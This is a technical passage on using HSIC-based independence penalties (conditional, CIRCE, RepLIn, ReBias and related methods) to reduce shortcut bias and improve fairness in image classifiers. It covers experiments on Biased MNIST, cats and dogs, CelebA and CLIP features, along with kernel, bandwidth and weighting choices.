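Multiplying by R shrinks the part of the other two matrices that the class labels explain, but this version shrinks it too little. With exact-match kernels and C equally common classes, R multiplies that part by C/(C + 1). A perfect classifier therefore still receives (C/(C + 1))² of the unconditional penalty, which is 44% for two classes and 83% for ten. Dividing M_c by mε instead of m, where ε is a small constant, corrects this. With ε = 0.001, the share for ten classes falls from 83% to about 0.01%.

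The formula's second weakness is that it combines the covariances from different classes before squaring them, so opposite ones can cancel. Suppose the images show zeros and ones, with half of each digit red and half blue. Let a feature equal the colour for zeros and the opposite colour for ones. As ε approaches zero, the formula gives 0 for this feature, although anyone who knows the digit can read the colour from it. The per-class average gives 1/4 because it squares each class's covariance before averaging. For a classifier with a modest number of classes, the per-class average is simpler and safer.

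Continuous labels don't divide the data into classes, so *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) regresses the variables on the label and applies ordinary HSIC to the residuals.

### Experiments with crosses, squares, cats and dogs

Reimers and colleagues first compared the two criteria on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image shows a cross or a square, and both shapes have the same number of bright pixels. In the training set, every cross is green and every square is violet, but in the test set shape and colour are independent. In Setup I, the label is the shape and the bias variable is the mean colour. Setup II swaps them. The training set has 600 images, and the network has two convolutional and two dense layers. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased test set, averaged over 100 random starts, with standard errors.

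| Method | Setup I | Setup II |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.9% ± 1.6 | 79.1% ± 1.6 |
| Four earlier adversarial methods (range) | 73.6–77.1% | 75.0–83.7% |
| HSIC, unconditional | 74.4% ± 1.1 | 59.0% ± 1.1 |
| HSIC, conditional | 84.6% ± 2.1 | 86.8% ± 1.3 |
| Mutual information, unconditional | 58.3% ± 1.0 | 83.3% ± 1.1 |
| Mutual information, conditional | 84.0% ± 1.4 | 87.1% ± 1.2 |
| Maximum correlation, unconditional | 75.7% ± 1.6 | 80.7% ± 1.5 |
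| Maximum correlation, conditional | 85.4% ± 1.3 | 86.7% ± 1.3 |

Conditioning on the label helped with HSIC, mutual information and maximum correlation in both setups, so the improvement is not specific to HSIC. Mutual information is an information-theoretic measure of dependence, and maximum correlation is the highest correlation between any function of the features and any function of the bias variable. The adversarial methods train a second network to predict the bias.

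The advantage over using no penalty is less certain. For conditional HSIC, it is 2.7 percentage points in Setup I, about one standard error of the difference, and 7.7 points in Setup II, which is well beyond chance.

Two things probably help explain why any method worked at all, given that colour and shape identify the label equally well in training. First, noise in the images makes the greens of different crosses vary slightly, so a conditional penalty can still discourage features that follow the exact shade. Second, Reimers and colleagues tuned the settings on an unbiased validation set, which contains information about which cue they want. An engineer with only biased data could not tune the penalty this way.

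They also restricted the search to penalty weights from the original publications, because a weight of zero would have let every method match the plain network. The low scores of the unconditional methods therefore show how those methods perform when the penalty weight cannot be zero. For unconditional HSIC in Setup I, the search selected a weight of 0.003, about a twentieth of the 0.0625 selected for conditional HSIC, and accuracy was still lower than the plain network's.

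The second experiment used photographs of cats and dogs labeled as having dark or light fur. Reimers and colleagues built eleven training sets of 2,469 images each. In each set, a given share of the dogs had dark fur and the same share of the cats had light fur, so 50% means no bias. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch because the usual pretraining collection contains thousands of dogs. The table shows accuracy on an unbiased test set, averaged over three runs.

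| Dogs with dark fur | No penalty | Unconditional HSIC | Conditional HSIC | Conditional minus unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 2.9 |
| 40% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% | −0.3 |
| 60% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% | 2.4 |
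| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% | 3.4 |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% | 1.0 |

The gap between the two versions tends to grow with the bias, as the theorem suggests, but nearly disappears at 0% and 100%, where fur colour is constant within each class and a conditional penalty therefore has no dependence to remove. Reimers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.858 between the strength of the bias and the gap. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.87 without the two extremes, but only 0.28 with them.

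Most of the gap arises because the unconditional penalty hurt accuracy. Over the eight biased sets between the extremes, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average compared with no penalty, while the conditional version raised it by 0.9 on average and 1.8 at most. This is good evidence against the unconditional penalty for this kind of bias, but it shows only a small benefit from the conditional one.

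Most of the trained networks also still depended on the bias, according to the preprint's independence tests at the 1% level. Four of the 24 networks trained with conditional HSIC on those eight training sets passed the HSIC-based test, the same number as without any penalty. In Setup I, none of the 100 networks trained with conditional HSIC passed. The higher accuracies therefore do not mean that the penalty made the predictions independent of colour. If Reimers and colleagues used their conditional formula without a small ε, the penalty was also only partly conditional.

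### CIRCE: centring the bias variable in advance

Splitting each batch by class leaves few images per estimate, and it is impossible when the label is continuous. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid the split with a measure called CIRCE, short for Conditional Independence Regression Covariance. It relies on a result that J. J. Daudin published in 1980. Features Z and bias variable B are independent given Y exactly when

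E[g(Z) × (h(B, Y) − E[h(B, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The expression in the inner brackets is what remains of the bias variable after subtracting what the label predicts. Only the bias side needs this centring. It doesn't involve the network, so an engineer can compute it once before training and then penalise the ordinary covariance between it and the features.

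In Biased MNIST, the centring requires only the colour frequencies for each digit. Ten indicators represent the colour, and the centring subtracts each indicator's average for that digit. At ρ = 0.99, a bias-aligned image has 0.01 for its own colour and about −0.001 for each of the others. A bias-conflicting image has −0.99 for the colour assigned to its digit and almost 1 for its actual colour. These rare images therefore get nearly all the weight, which makes sense because they are the ones that distinguish colour from shape.

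The estimate from a batch is

CIRCE = tr(K(M ⊙ L*))/(m(m − 1)),

where L* contains the inner products of the centred bias vectors and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. With an exact-match kernel on the labels, M removes all pairs of images from different classes. The true value is then a sum of the within-class HSIC values, weighted by the squares of the class frequencies. For ten equally common digits, it is one tenth of the per-class average. For categorical labels, CIRCE therefore measures nearly the same thing as the simple method. Its advantage is that the class averages of the bias variable come from a large set of images instead of from a few in each batch.

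With continuous labels, kernel ridge regression on held-out data estimates the averages. Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with two alternatives. HSCIC, another kernel measure of conditional dependence, needs three times as many regressions, two of which must be repeated on every batch. The generalised covariance measure, GCM, uses only the residuals of the variables themselves, so it can miss nonlinear dependence. In one test, the network had to predict the vertical position of simple shapes in images, with the horizontal position serving as a shortcut. CIRCE and GCM performed similarly when the relation between the positions was linear. When it was nonlinear, CIRCE had the lowest error on data without the shortcut, HSCIC came second and GCM did poorly. When the task was to estimate camera pose from photographs of faces despite varying illumination, CIRCE did only slightly better than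 HSCIC.

Later results are mixed. Kavak and colleagues compared these methods with two penalties of their own, which use a conditional form of distance correlation. For birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, balanced accuracy on unbiased data was 73.0% without a penalty, 85.3% with HSCIC, 87.4% with sDISCO, the faster of the two new penalties, and 89.4% with CIRCE. On a three-way classification of face pose, CIRCE reached only 68.1%, behind HSCIC at 70.8% and sDISCO at 77.0%. All of these penalties target independence given the label, yet their results differ, so the measure and its settings matter as well as the criterion. Kavak and colleagues also selected their models on unbiased validation data.

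### Images whose bias value was set at random

If an engineer can change the bias directly, unconditional independence is the right requirement for the changed images. For example, if the engineer recolours 1,000 training digits at random, colour and digit become independent among those images. A perfect classifier then has an HSIC of zero on them, so the engineer can apply the penalty to them alone. If the engineer instead selects the existing bias-conflicting images, some dependence remains because a digit in that group never has its own assigned colour. With exact-match kernels, this dependence is only about 0.001.

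*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) develops this approach under the name RepLIn. In causal research, an intervention means setting a variable by hand. RepLIn trains one set of features for the cause and another for the variable that was set. It penalises the normalised HSIC between the two sets only on the samples from interventions. A further term encourages each set to depend on its own label, because features that carry no information would also be independent.

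Sreekumar and Boddeti show that ordinary training on a mixture of data is not enough in their linear model, because the best predictor on the training data gives the bias some weight unless every sample comes from an intervention. They tested RepLIn on artificial points arranged like the blades of a windmill. The task was to identify a point's blade type, and distance from the centre served as a shortcut. With interventions in 1% of the training samples, ordinary training reached 60.2% accuracy on intervened test data. Giving the intervened samples the same total weight as the others raised accuracy to 70.2%, and adding the RepLIn penalties raised it to 78.4%. With interventions in half the samples, the three accuracies were 76.9%, 73.7% and 88.5%.

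The improvement was less reliable in a test with five related variables, where RepLIn helped greatly when half the data came from interventions but gave no consistent gain when the share was 10% or less. The method also requires the engineer to know which samples involved an intervention and which variables normally influence the changed one. Recolouring a background satisfies this easily, but removing a ruler from a skin image without leaving a trace is harder.

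### When to demand independence over all images

Without interventions, the right criterion depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a prediction stay the same if the bias variable had been different and everything else had stayed fixed. This can't be observed directly in ordinary data, but it implies a form of independence that can be measured. If the label causes the input, as the choice of digit causes the pen strokes, the prediction must be independent of the bias given the label. If the input causes the label and a common cause links the label to the bias, the prediction must be independent of the bias over all the data.

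Their example of the second case is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. The text influences the readers' votes, and the type of product may influence both the votes and the reviewer's mood. The unconditional penalty made this model more robust when the link between mood and helpfulness changed. In another task, predicting whether a review concerned clothing, the product category influenced the text, and the conditional penalty worked better. The unconditional penalty made that model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, so choosing the wrong penalty can be worse than using none.

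Even the right independence criterion does not guarantee that a classifier ignores the bias. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a predictor is to counterfactual invariance, which here means that changing the bias in an image would not change the prediction. An engineer who can alter the bias in test images should therefore check whether the predictions change.

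Sometimes the goal is independence over all the data. In fairness research, demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex, and equalised odds requires independence given the true label. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) includes HSIC among the dependence penalties that people use for demographic parity. An employer who wants a model to predict high absence for the same share of men as women needs the unconditional penalty. Equalised odds would let the shares differ if actual absence differs between men and women.

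Demographic parity forces a classifier to make errors when the true rates differ between groups. Suppose two groups are equally large and the correct answer is "yes" for 30% of one and 10% of the other. If the classifier predicts "yes" at the same rate for both, at least 10% of all its predictions are wrong. Some institutions may accept these errors, for example because they attribute the difference in the labels to past unfairness. When the bias is the background colour of a digit, there is no such reason to accept them.

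## Training with bias labels: the loss, the settings and the ways they fail

When every training image has a bias label, the engineer can add HSIC directly to the classification loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × HSIC(Z, B).

The penalty weight λ controls how much the classification loss can rise to reduce dependence. The conditional penalty replaces the second term with the average HSIC within classes and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

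### The training loop

One training step on Biased MNIST goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of m images with their digit labels and background colours.
2. Pass the images through the encoder to get the features and through the classifier to get the class scores. Compute the cross-entropy.
3. Fill in the kernel matrix K from the features and the kernel matrix L from the colours.
4. Centre both matrices and compute the plug-in estimate of HSIC from them. The corrected estimator uses the uncentred matrices instead.
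5. Multiply the estimate by λ and add it to the cross-entropy.
6. Backpropagate the total and update the weights.

L depends only on the bias labels, so the penalty's gradient reaches the network through K. If Z is a hidden layer, the penalty affects only the encoder's weights, and the classifier's weights get their gradient from the cross-entropy alone. The penalty applies only during training, so the network needs no bias labels to classify new images.

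### What the gradient does to a pair of images

With a Gaussian kernel on the features, a step of gradient descent on the plug-in penalty moves the features of image i in the direction

2/((m − 1)²σ²) × Σ (L_c)ᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ),

where L_c is the centred colour matrix and the sum runs over the other images j. The vector zᵢ − zⱼ points away from image j, so a positive entry of L_c pushes the pair apart and a negative entry pulls it together.

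With ten equally common colours and an exact-match kernel, the entry is 0.9 for two images of the same colour and −0.1 for two of different colours. The loss therefore pushes each red image strongly away from the few other red images and pulls it weakly towards the many images of other colours. The pushes and pulls cancel when the red images are spread through feature space in the same way as the rest.

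The penalty's strength also depends on the distance between two images, peaking when they are exactly one bandwidth, σ, apart. It falls to 16% of the peak at a tenth of a bandwidth and 5% at three bandwidths, so the penalty has little effect on pairs that are much closer or much further apart than σ.

### Features or outputs

If the features are independent of the colour, so is everything a later layer computes from them. A penalty on the features therefore also covers classifiers trained on them later. A penalty on the outputs is less strict, because the features may still contain the colour as long as the class scores do not vary with it. Outputs also have few dimensions, which usually makes their dependence on the colour easier to estimate from a batch.

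Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, prove a guarantee for penalised features followed by a linear classifier. Take the average class scores for each value of the bias variable, and let the gap be the largest distance between two of these averages. Then

gap ≤ c × w × √(Cd) × √HSIC(Z, B),

where HSIC uses linear kernels, w is the largest absolute weight in the classifier, C is the number of classes and d is the number of features. The constant c is at most √2 divided by the share of the rarest bias value. In their trained networks, the bound was between 2.0 and 14.3 times the actual gap. Because it contains w, a low HSIC guarantees little when the classifier's weights are large.

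### Choosing the kernels

*Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) proves that HSIC with an exact-match kernel on the bias variable equals a weighted sum of squared maximum mean discrepancies, one for each pair of bias values. With two values of frequency p and 1 − p, the weight is 2p²(1 − p)². The weight is 0.125 if a ruler appears in half the images, but only 0.0045, about 28 times smaller, if it appears in 5% of them. Removing the bias from a rare artefact therefore requires a larger λ or batches that contain the artefact more often.

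A Gaussian kernel on a two-valued label gives the same penalty as an exact-match kernel up to a constant factor, so choosing between them only rescales λ. The choice matters more for continuous variables. Sorting background colours into bins treats two nearly identical shades on either side of a boundary as completely different, whereas a Gaussian kernel on the colour values treats them as similar. Hue is an angle, so the engineer should code it as a point on a circle, which places 359° next to 1°.

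Ruis, Burghouts and Bucur (2021) found in *Independent Prototype Propagation for Zero-Shot Compositionality* that a Gaussian kernel on the features gave higher accuracy than a linear one on a task similar to Biased MNIST. Their network had to recognise combinations of three shapes and eight colours, including combinations that never occurred in training. They penalised the dependence of the shape features on the colour label and of the colour features on the shape label, and averaged the two penalties.

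A linear kernel on the outputs detects only differences in averages, which is enough if the aim is only to equalise average predictions. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* points out that requiring full independence can reduce accuracy even when the averages are already equal.

### Several bias variables at once

Skin images may contain both rulers and ink. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to handle several attributes with a dependence penalty. One is to add up a separate penalty for each attribute, and the other is to treat the attributes as a single joint variable.

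Adding the penalties can miss a combination, just as scoring features one at a time can. Suppose rulers and ink each appear in half the images, independently of each other. Both penalties are then zero for a feature that is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. A joint kernel that counts a match only when both attributes agree would detect this feature, but it also divides each batch into smaller groups. Four two-valued attributes have 16 combinations, so a batch of 256 has an average of 16 images per combination.

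### The bandwidth

A common choice for σ is the median distance between the features of two images, which Ruis and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use. This choice adapts to the spread of the features and requires no search. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) also uses the median distance when measuring dependence between features, but for features that pass through a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, it uses the standard deviation of the positive activations instead.

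The median distance can be a poor bandwidth when one bias value is rare. If 10% of the images contain a ruler and the two groups form tight, distant clusters, 82% of pairs lie within a cluster, so the median is a small within-cluster distance. Pairs from different clusters are then many bandwidths apart, where the gradient is almost zero, so HSIC is high but training can hardly reduce it. Summing several Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths avoids relying on a single scale.

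*Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) found the median ineffective for models with high-dimensional inputs because of numerical instability. That work ranks model inputs by importance rather than training image classifiers, but classifiers' feature vectors often have hundreds of dimensions too. Shkabrii and colleagues divide the squared distance by the number of features, so a fixed σ stays usable for layers of different widths. They report similar results across a range of bandwidths.

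### How a network can shrink its features

A fixed bandwidth lets the network lower the penalty without removing any information about colour. For example, suppose four images with colours (0, 0, 1, 1) form two tight clusters in feature space, one per colour, at distance 1. With σ = 1, images from different clusters have a similarity of exp(−1/2), or 0.607, and the plug-in HSIC is 4(1 − 0.607)/9 = 0.175. If the encoder multiplies every feature by 0.1, the similarity rises to 0.995 and HSIC falls to 0.0022. Colour is still as easy to read from the features, because a classifier with weights ten times as large produces the same scores.

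Training encourages this because the HSIC penalty shrinks the encoder's features while the cross-entropy enlarges the classifier's weights to compensate. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, discourages this but does not rule it out.

The simplest remedy is to normalise the features before computing K. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas divide each feature vector by its length in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* (2018). All the vectors then have the same length, but a large constant in one coordinate would still make them nearly parallel, leaving little spread. Standardising each feature to mean zero and variance one over the batch also removes the constant.

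Another remedy is to recompute the median bandwidth σ for every batch and backpropagate through the median. If the code treats σ as a constant during backpropagation, each step still shrinks the features, even though the next batch's bandwidth cancels the resulting drop in HSIC.

CKA, a normalised form of HSIC, also corrects for scale. The table compares these options on the four-image batch. Its last column is for a different case, with one image for each combination of two digits and two colours. In that case, one feature coordinate is 0 or 1 depending on the digit, and another is 0 or 0.1 depending on the colour.

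| Penalty (plug-in estimates) | Colour clusters at distance 1 | All features × 0.1 | Small colour coordinate beside a large digit coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, σ = 1 | 0.175 | 0.0022 | 0.0018 |
| HSIC, σ = median distance | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.0018 |
| HSIC, standardised features, σ = 1 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.218 |
| CKA, σ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |

The median bandwidth and CKA correct for overall scale but do not solve the problem in the last column. A linear classifier could predict the colour perfectly there, yet both penalties are close to zero because the digit accounts for nearly all the distance between images. Standardising helps in this example, but it would fail if the network mixed digit and colour, for instance by storing the digit plus a little colour in one coordinate and the digit minus a little colour in the other.

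Shkabrii and colleagues and *The HSIC Bottleneck* (2019), which trains networks with HSIC instead of backpropagation, use a stronger normalisation. It enlarges weak directions in the kernel space as well as correcting the overall scale:

tr[K_c(K_c + εmI)⁻¹ L_c(L_c + εmI)⁻¹],

where K_c is the centred feature matrix and ε is a small constant. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the three cases in the table score 0.99, 0.71 and 0.67. But ε must not be too small. As it approaches zero, any batch in which all images have different features gets the maximum score under a Gaussian kernel, whether or not the features depend on colour. Papers call both this formula and CKA "normalised HSIC", so an engineer copying a setting should check which one it belongs to.

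### The penalty weight

The right size of λ depends on the scale of the penalty. In Biased MNIST, cross-entropy starts near 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. HSIC between Gaussian-kernel features and ten equally common colours cannot exceed 0.09, so λ = 1 would hardly change the total loss. In a search across four datasets, Shkabrii and colleagues selected values of λ between 50 and 300 for ordinary HSIC on the outputs, and between 0.3 and 1.5 for their normalised penalty on the features.

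Early in training, the network can reduce the penalty most easily by making all features alike, which also prevents it from learning the digits. In preliminary experiments, Shkabrii and colleagues found that fairness penalties worked better on a classifier that had already learned the task. They therefore trained with cross-entropy alone for the first 50 of 150 steps before adding the penalty. A more gradual option is to raise the penalty's weight in proportion to the step number until it reaches λ. With either schedule, the network may learn to use the colour before the penalty takes full effect, and the penalty then has to undo this.

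In *FairerCLIP* (2024), Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti found that accuracy on the worst-classified group rose with the penalty weight λ up to a point and then fell. They could locate that point because their validation images had bias labels. Choosing λ is harder without unbiased validation data.

### Lighting and gender in photographs of faces

Lopez and colleagues tested HSIC on a continuous bias variable, the direction of the light in photographs of 38 people. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a random vector from which it can reconstruct the image. The vector had to identify the person without depending on the light. Training used only 190 images, five per person. An earlier method sorted the light directions into five groups and penalised the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them, while HSIC could use the exact direction. After training,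 Lopez and colleagues fitted simple models to predict the light from the vector, so larger errors in the last two columns mean that the vector contains less information about the light.

| Information about the light, and penalty | Person identified correctly | Lighting group predicted wrongly (logistic regression) | Error in light direction (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups, no penalty | 74% | 1% | 14.0° |
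| Five groups, MMD | 69% | 42% | 23.6° |
| Exact direction, no penalty | 75% | 10% | 12.3° |
| Exact direction, HSIC | 75% | 29% | 36.2° |

HSIC tripled the error in the predicted light direction without making identification less accurate. But logistic regression still predicted the lighting group correctly for 71% of the images, so the vector was far from independent of the light. The older method removed more of the lighting information by that measure.

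Most other studies use CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A common task is to predict the attribute "attractive" independently of gender. In the training set used in *Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022), annotators had labelled 68% of the women and 28% of the men attractive. Gender is thus related to the label itself, unlike the background of a digit. These studies measure how far a penalty equalises predictions between groups, but not whether it improves accuracy on data without the correlation.

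Rajabi and colleagues changed the images rather than the classifiers. They trained a network to redraw each photograph, using a loss that added the squared pixel difference from the original to 0.07 times the HSIC between a fixed classifier's predictions of attractiveness and of gender. They then applied classifiers trained on the original photographs to the redrawn ones. For attributes whose labels depend on perceived gender, the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions fell from 25.5 to 14.6 percentage points. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive images above negative ones, fell from 79.0% to 73.2%. They also tested adding balanced synthetic images to the training set, which kept average precision at 76.3% but reduced the difference only to 23.3 points.

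Both quantities in the penalty are predictions, which is a weakness of the design because a redrawn image that merely confused the classifier about gender would also lower HSIC. The difference between actual men and women also narrowed, so the penalty did more than confuse the classifier. This does not show that it removed gender from the images.

Quadrianto and colleagues also redrew the photographs, but applied HSIC only among those labelled attractive, summing it over three layers of a pretrained network. They maximised the HSIC between gender and the part of the image they had removed. They then trained one classifier on the original images and one on the redrawn ones, and compared the shares of attractive-labelled women and men that each recognised. The gap between women and men was 33.8 points with the original images. It fell to 22.8 with the plug-in estimator and to 18.7 with the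 corrected estimator at the same weight, while accuracy stayed within half a point of the original 80.6%. This favours the corrected estimator, although they report no variation between runs for these figures.

Their method also shows what the penalty changed. In the images, the changes were mainly to the lips and eyes. When they applied the method to lists of attributes instead of pixels, 647 men whom the classifier had wrongly rejected were now correctly classified as attractive. Of these men, 641 now had the attribute "heavy makeup" and 639 had "wearing lipstick". The penalty had equalised the predictions largely by giving men attributes that the classifier associated with attractive women.

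Shkabrii and colleagues compared penalties on the features and on the outputs of a ResNet-18. Their own method, FairSplit, learns which features to pass to the classifier and which to set aside. It lowers the HSIC between gender and the features it passes on, and raises it for the features it sets aside, so that those hold the information about gender instead. The table gives averages over five runs, and the gap is the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions.

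| Method | Average precision | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.5% | 52.8 |
| HSIC on all features | 80.7% | 26.6 |
| HSIC on outputs | 81.3% | 23.9 |
| FairSplit | 80.4% | 18.3 |

Penalising the outputs did slightly better on both measures than penalising all features, although the two penalties also differed in normalisation and weight. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the true labels differ by 40 points between the groups, and the predictions of every method with a penalty differed by less.

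Wrong bias labels did more harm than missing ones. With 30% of the gender labels missing, FairSplit's gap rose to 28.0 points, still about half the gap without a penalty. With 30% of them wrong, the benefit disappeared. An engineer labelling rulers by hand should therefore leave doubtful images unlabelled rather than guess.

### Pretrained image-text models

CLIP is a pretrained model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of short text descriptions. Dehdashtian and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and learn new features on top of its image and text features. Their objective rewards dependence on the label and agreement between image and text, and penalises dependence on the bias variable. They measure dependence with a simplified HSIC, which sums the squared covariances between each new feature and functions of the bias variable. When the bias variable is categorical,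 this measure detects only differences in average features between categories, as does HSIC with a linear kernel on the features.

This simplification lets them replace gradient descent with a series of eigenvalue problems. They also require the new features to be nearly uncorrelated and to have variances close to one, which prevents the features from shrinking overall and rules out the small colour coordinate in the earlier example.

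When the task was to classify hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the bias variable, adding the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 72.2% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 89.3%. On images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the method reached 86.0% on the worst group, compared with 65.4% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features, but its average accuracy was lower, at 92.2% compared with 97.7%. With a smaller version of CLIP, the method reached 75.4% on the worst group of birds, while a competing method that does not use HSIC reached 82.5%.

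In these tests the training images had no bias labels. Dehdashtian and colleagues used CLIP's own predictions of gender or background instead, and needed true bias labels only for validation. This saves much labelling when a pretrained model can recognise the bias from a description.

Shkabrii and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to a new task. They trained a small network on fixed CLIP features to predict high cheekbones, using FairSplit to limit dependence on gender. They then trained a new linear classifier on the resulting features, without gender labels, to predict whether a person is young. FairSplit reduced the gap between men and women from 21.4 to 9.1 points, and average precision fell from 96.5% to 93.1%.

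The features still contained information about gender, however. Across four CelebA tasks, a small nonlinear network predicted gender from the features with 89% to 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate CelebA test, much of the improvement remained when a nonlinear classifier was trained together with the penalty. But a nonlinear classifier trained later on the finished features, without the penalty, could depend on gender again.

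## Training without bias labels: independence from a deliberately biased network

Without labels for the background colours, an HSIC penalty must compare the features with something else. ReBias, the method for which Bahng and colleagues created Biased MNIST, uses the features of a second network that can detect colour but hardly any shape. The main network's loss is its cross-entropy plus the HSIC between the two sets of features, so the loss rises when the main network relies on features that the second network can also compute.

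The engineer now uses knowledge of the bias to design this biased network. For Biased MNIST, it has the same four convolutional layers as the main network, but with 1 × 1 filters instead of 7 × 7. A 1 × 1 filter processes each pixel separately, and the averaging step at the end discards the pixels' positions. The network can therefore learn which colours an image contains and how much of the image each one covers, but not how the strokes are arranged.

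### What the biased network has to capture

Bahng and colleagues set two conditions on the family G of biased networks. The recall condition requires that, for every joint distribution of images X and bias values B, some network g in G can predict the bias from the image, so that g(X) ≈ p(B | X). If this fails, the main network can use part of the bias without penalty. The precision condition, g(X) ⊥ S | B for every g in G, requires that the network's output carry no further information about the signal S once the bias value is known. Otherwise, the penalty also discourages the main network from using part of the signal.

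The 1 × 1 network comes close to meeting both conditions, but it can still measure how much of the image is white, and an eight usually takes more ink than a one. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the experiments and tried weaker correlations. Their 1 × 1 network had an unbiased accuracy of 10% at ρ = 0.98 and above, but 15.5% at ρ = 0.85. A classifier that used only colour would stay at 10%, so this network had learned something about the digits, probably the amount of ink. Bahng and colleagues do not require G to be perfect, because the classification loss rewards the main network for using signal that G happens to capture.

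Mucsányi and colleagues, whose textbook shares an author with ReBias, list two assumptions behind the method. The bias must be "myopic", meaning a model with a narrow view of the input can detect it, and the engineer must be able to build a family of models with only that narrow view. Texture meets the first assumption because small patches of an image reveal it. In video, the scenery is visible in any single frame, so a network that processes frames separately can serve as the biased network.

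### The objective and the two updates

With f for the main network and g for the biased one, the objective is

min over f { L(f) + λ × max over g in G [ HSIC₁(f, g) − λ_g L(g) ] }.

L(f) is the main network's cross-entropy. HSIC₁(f, g) is the corrected estimate of the dependence between the two networks' features, which are taken after the averaging step and before the linear classifier. The inner maximisation selects the biased network whose features depend most on those of the main network. A single fixed g would not be enough, since another network in G might respond to colour differently. L(g) is the biased network's cross-entropy on the digit labels. Subtracting it favours networks that predict the digit well, which a 1 × 1 network can do only by using the colour.

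Training approximates this objective with two updates on each batch:

1. Hold g fixed and update f to reduce L(f) + λ HSIC₁(f, g).
2. Hold f fixed and update g to reduce L(g) − λ_g HSIC₁(f, g).

The weight λ_g multiplies the biased network's classification loss in the objective, but it multiplies HSIC in the update rule. This difference disappears at λ_g = 1, the value used in all the experiments, but raising λ_g has opposite effects in the two versions. The code that Bahng and colleagues released follows the update rule, so setting λ_g to zero in that code trains g on classification alone.

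For Biased MNIST, λ is also 1, both Gaussian kernels have a bandwidth of 1, and training runs for 80 epochs in batches of 256. The Adam optimiser starts with a learning rate of 0.001 and divides it by ten every 20 epochs. Only the main network is used after training.

With a weight of 1, the penalty is small beside the initial cross-entropy, but cross-entropy falls quickly once a network learns the colours. A classifier that uses colour alone can reach a cross-entropy of about 0.08 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.01 at ρ = 0.999. HSIC is about 0.09 if both networks separate the ten colours cleanly, so by then the penalty is a large part of the loss. Because the bandwidth is fixed, the classifier could still lower the penalty by shrinking its features. Batch normalisation in each layer limits this but doesn't rule it out, because its scale factors are trainable.

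### Why independence from the biased network should help

Bahng and colleagues prove what independence means when both networks are linear and the input is normally distributed. Let f(x) = Wx + a and g(x) = Vx + b, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the input. The covariance of the two outputs is

Cov(f(X), g(X)) = WΣVᵀ.

The outputs are jointly normal, so they are independent exactly when their cross-covariance matrix is zero. With one output each, the condition is wᵀΣv = 0, where w and v are the weight vectors of f and g, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, this means that w and v are perpendicular. Moving an input along v then changes the output of g but not f, and the reverse holds for w.

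In a biased dataset, however, the input coordinates are correlated. Suppose the input consists of a bias value B and a signal S, each with variance 1, and their correlation is c. If g outputs B, then f is independent of g only if it is proportional to

S − cB.

At c = 0.99, f gives the bias almost as much weight as the signal, with the opposite sign, so it will make errors when the correlation disappears. This happens because ReBias encourages unconditional independence from the bias. With a moderate λ, the classification loss keeps the network from fully reaching this solution.

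Bahng and colleagues leave open what independence implies for non-linear networks. They argue informally that the penalty pushes and pulls pairs of images as described earlier, with the features of g in place of bias labels. A 1 × 1 network gives a red three and a red eight similar features, so the penalty pushes their features in the main network apart, and that network has to separate them by something other than colour. The 1 × 1 network gives a red three and a blue three different features, so the penalty brings their features in the main network closer together.

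But the penalty also pushes apart two red threes. At ρ = 0.99, about 98% of same-colour pairs show the same digit, so most of the pushing works against correct classification, and the cross-entropy has to counteract it. A useful pair must include a bias-conflicting image, and at ρ = 0.999 a batch of 256 contains only 0.26 such images on average. The argument makes it plausible that the network will move away from colour, but doesn't establish that the network will settle on shape.

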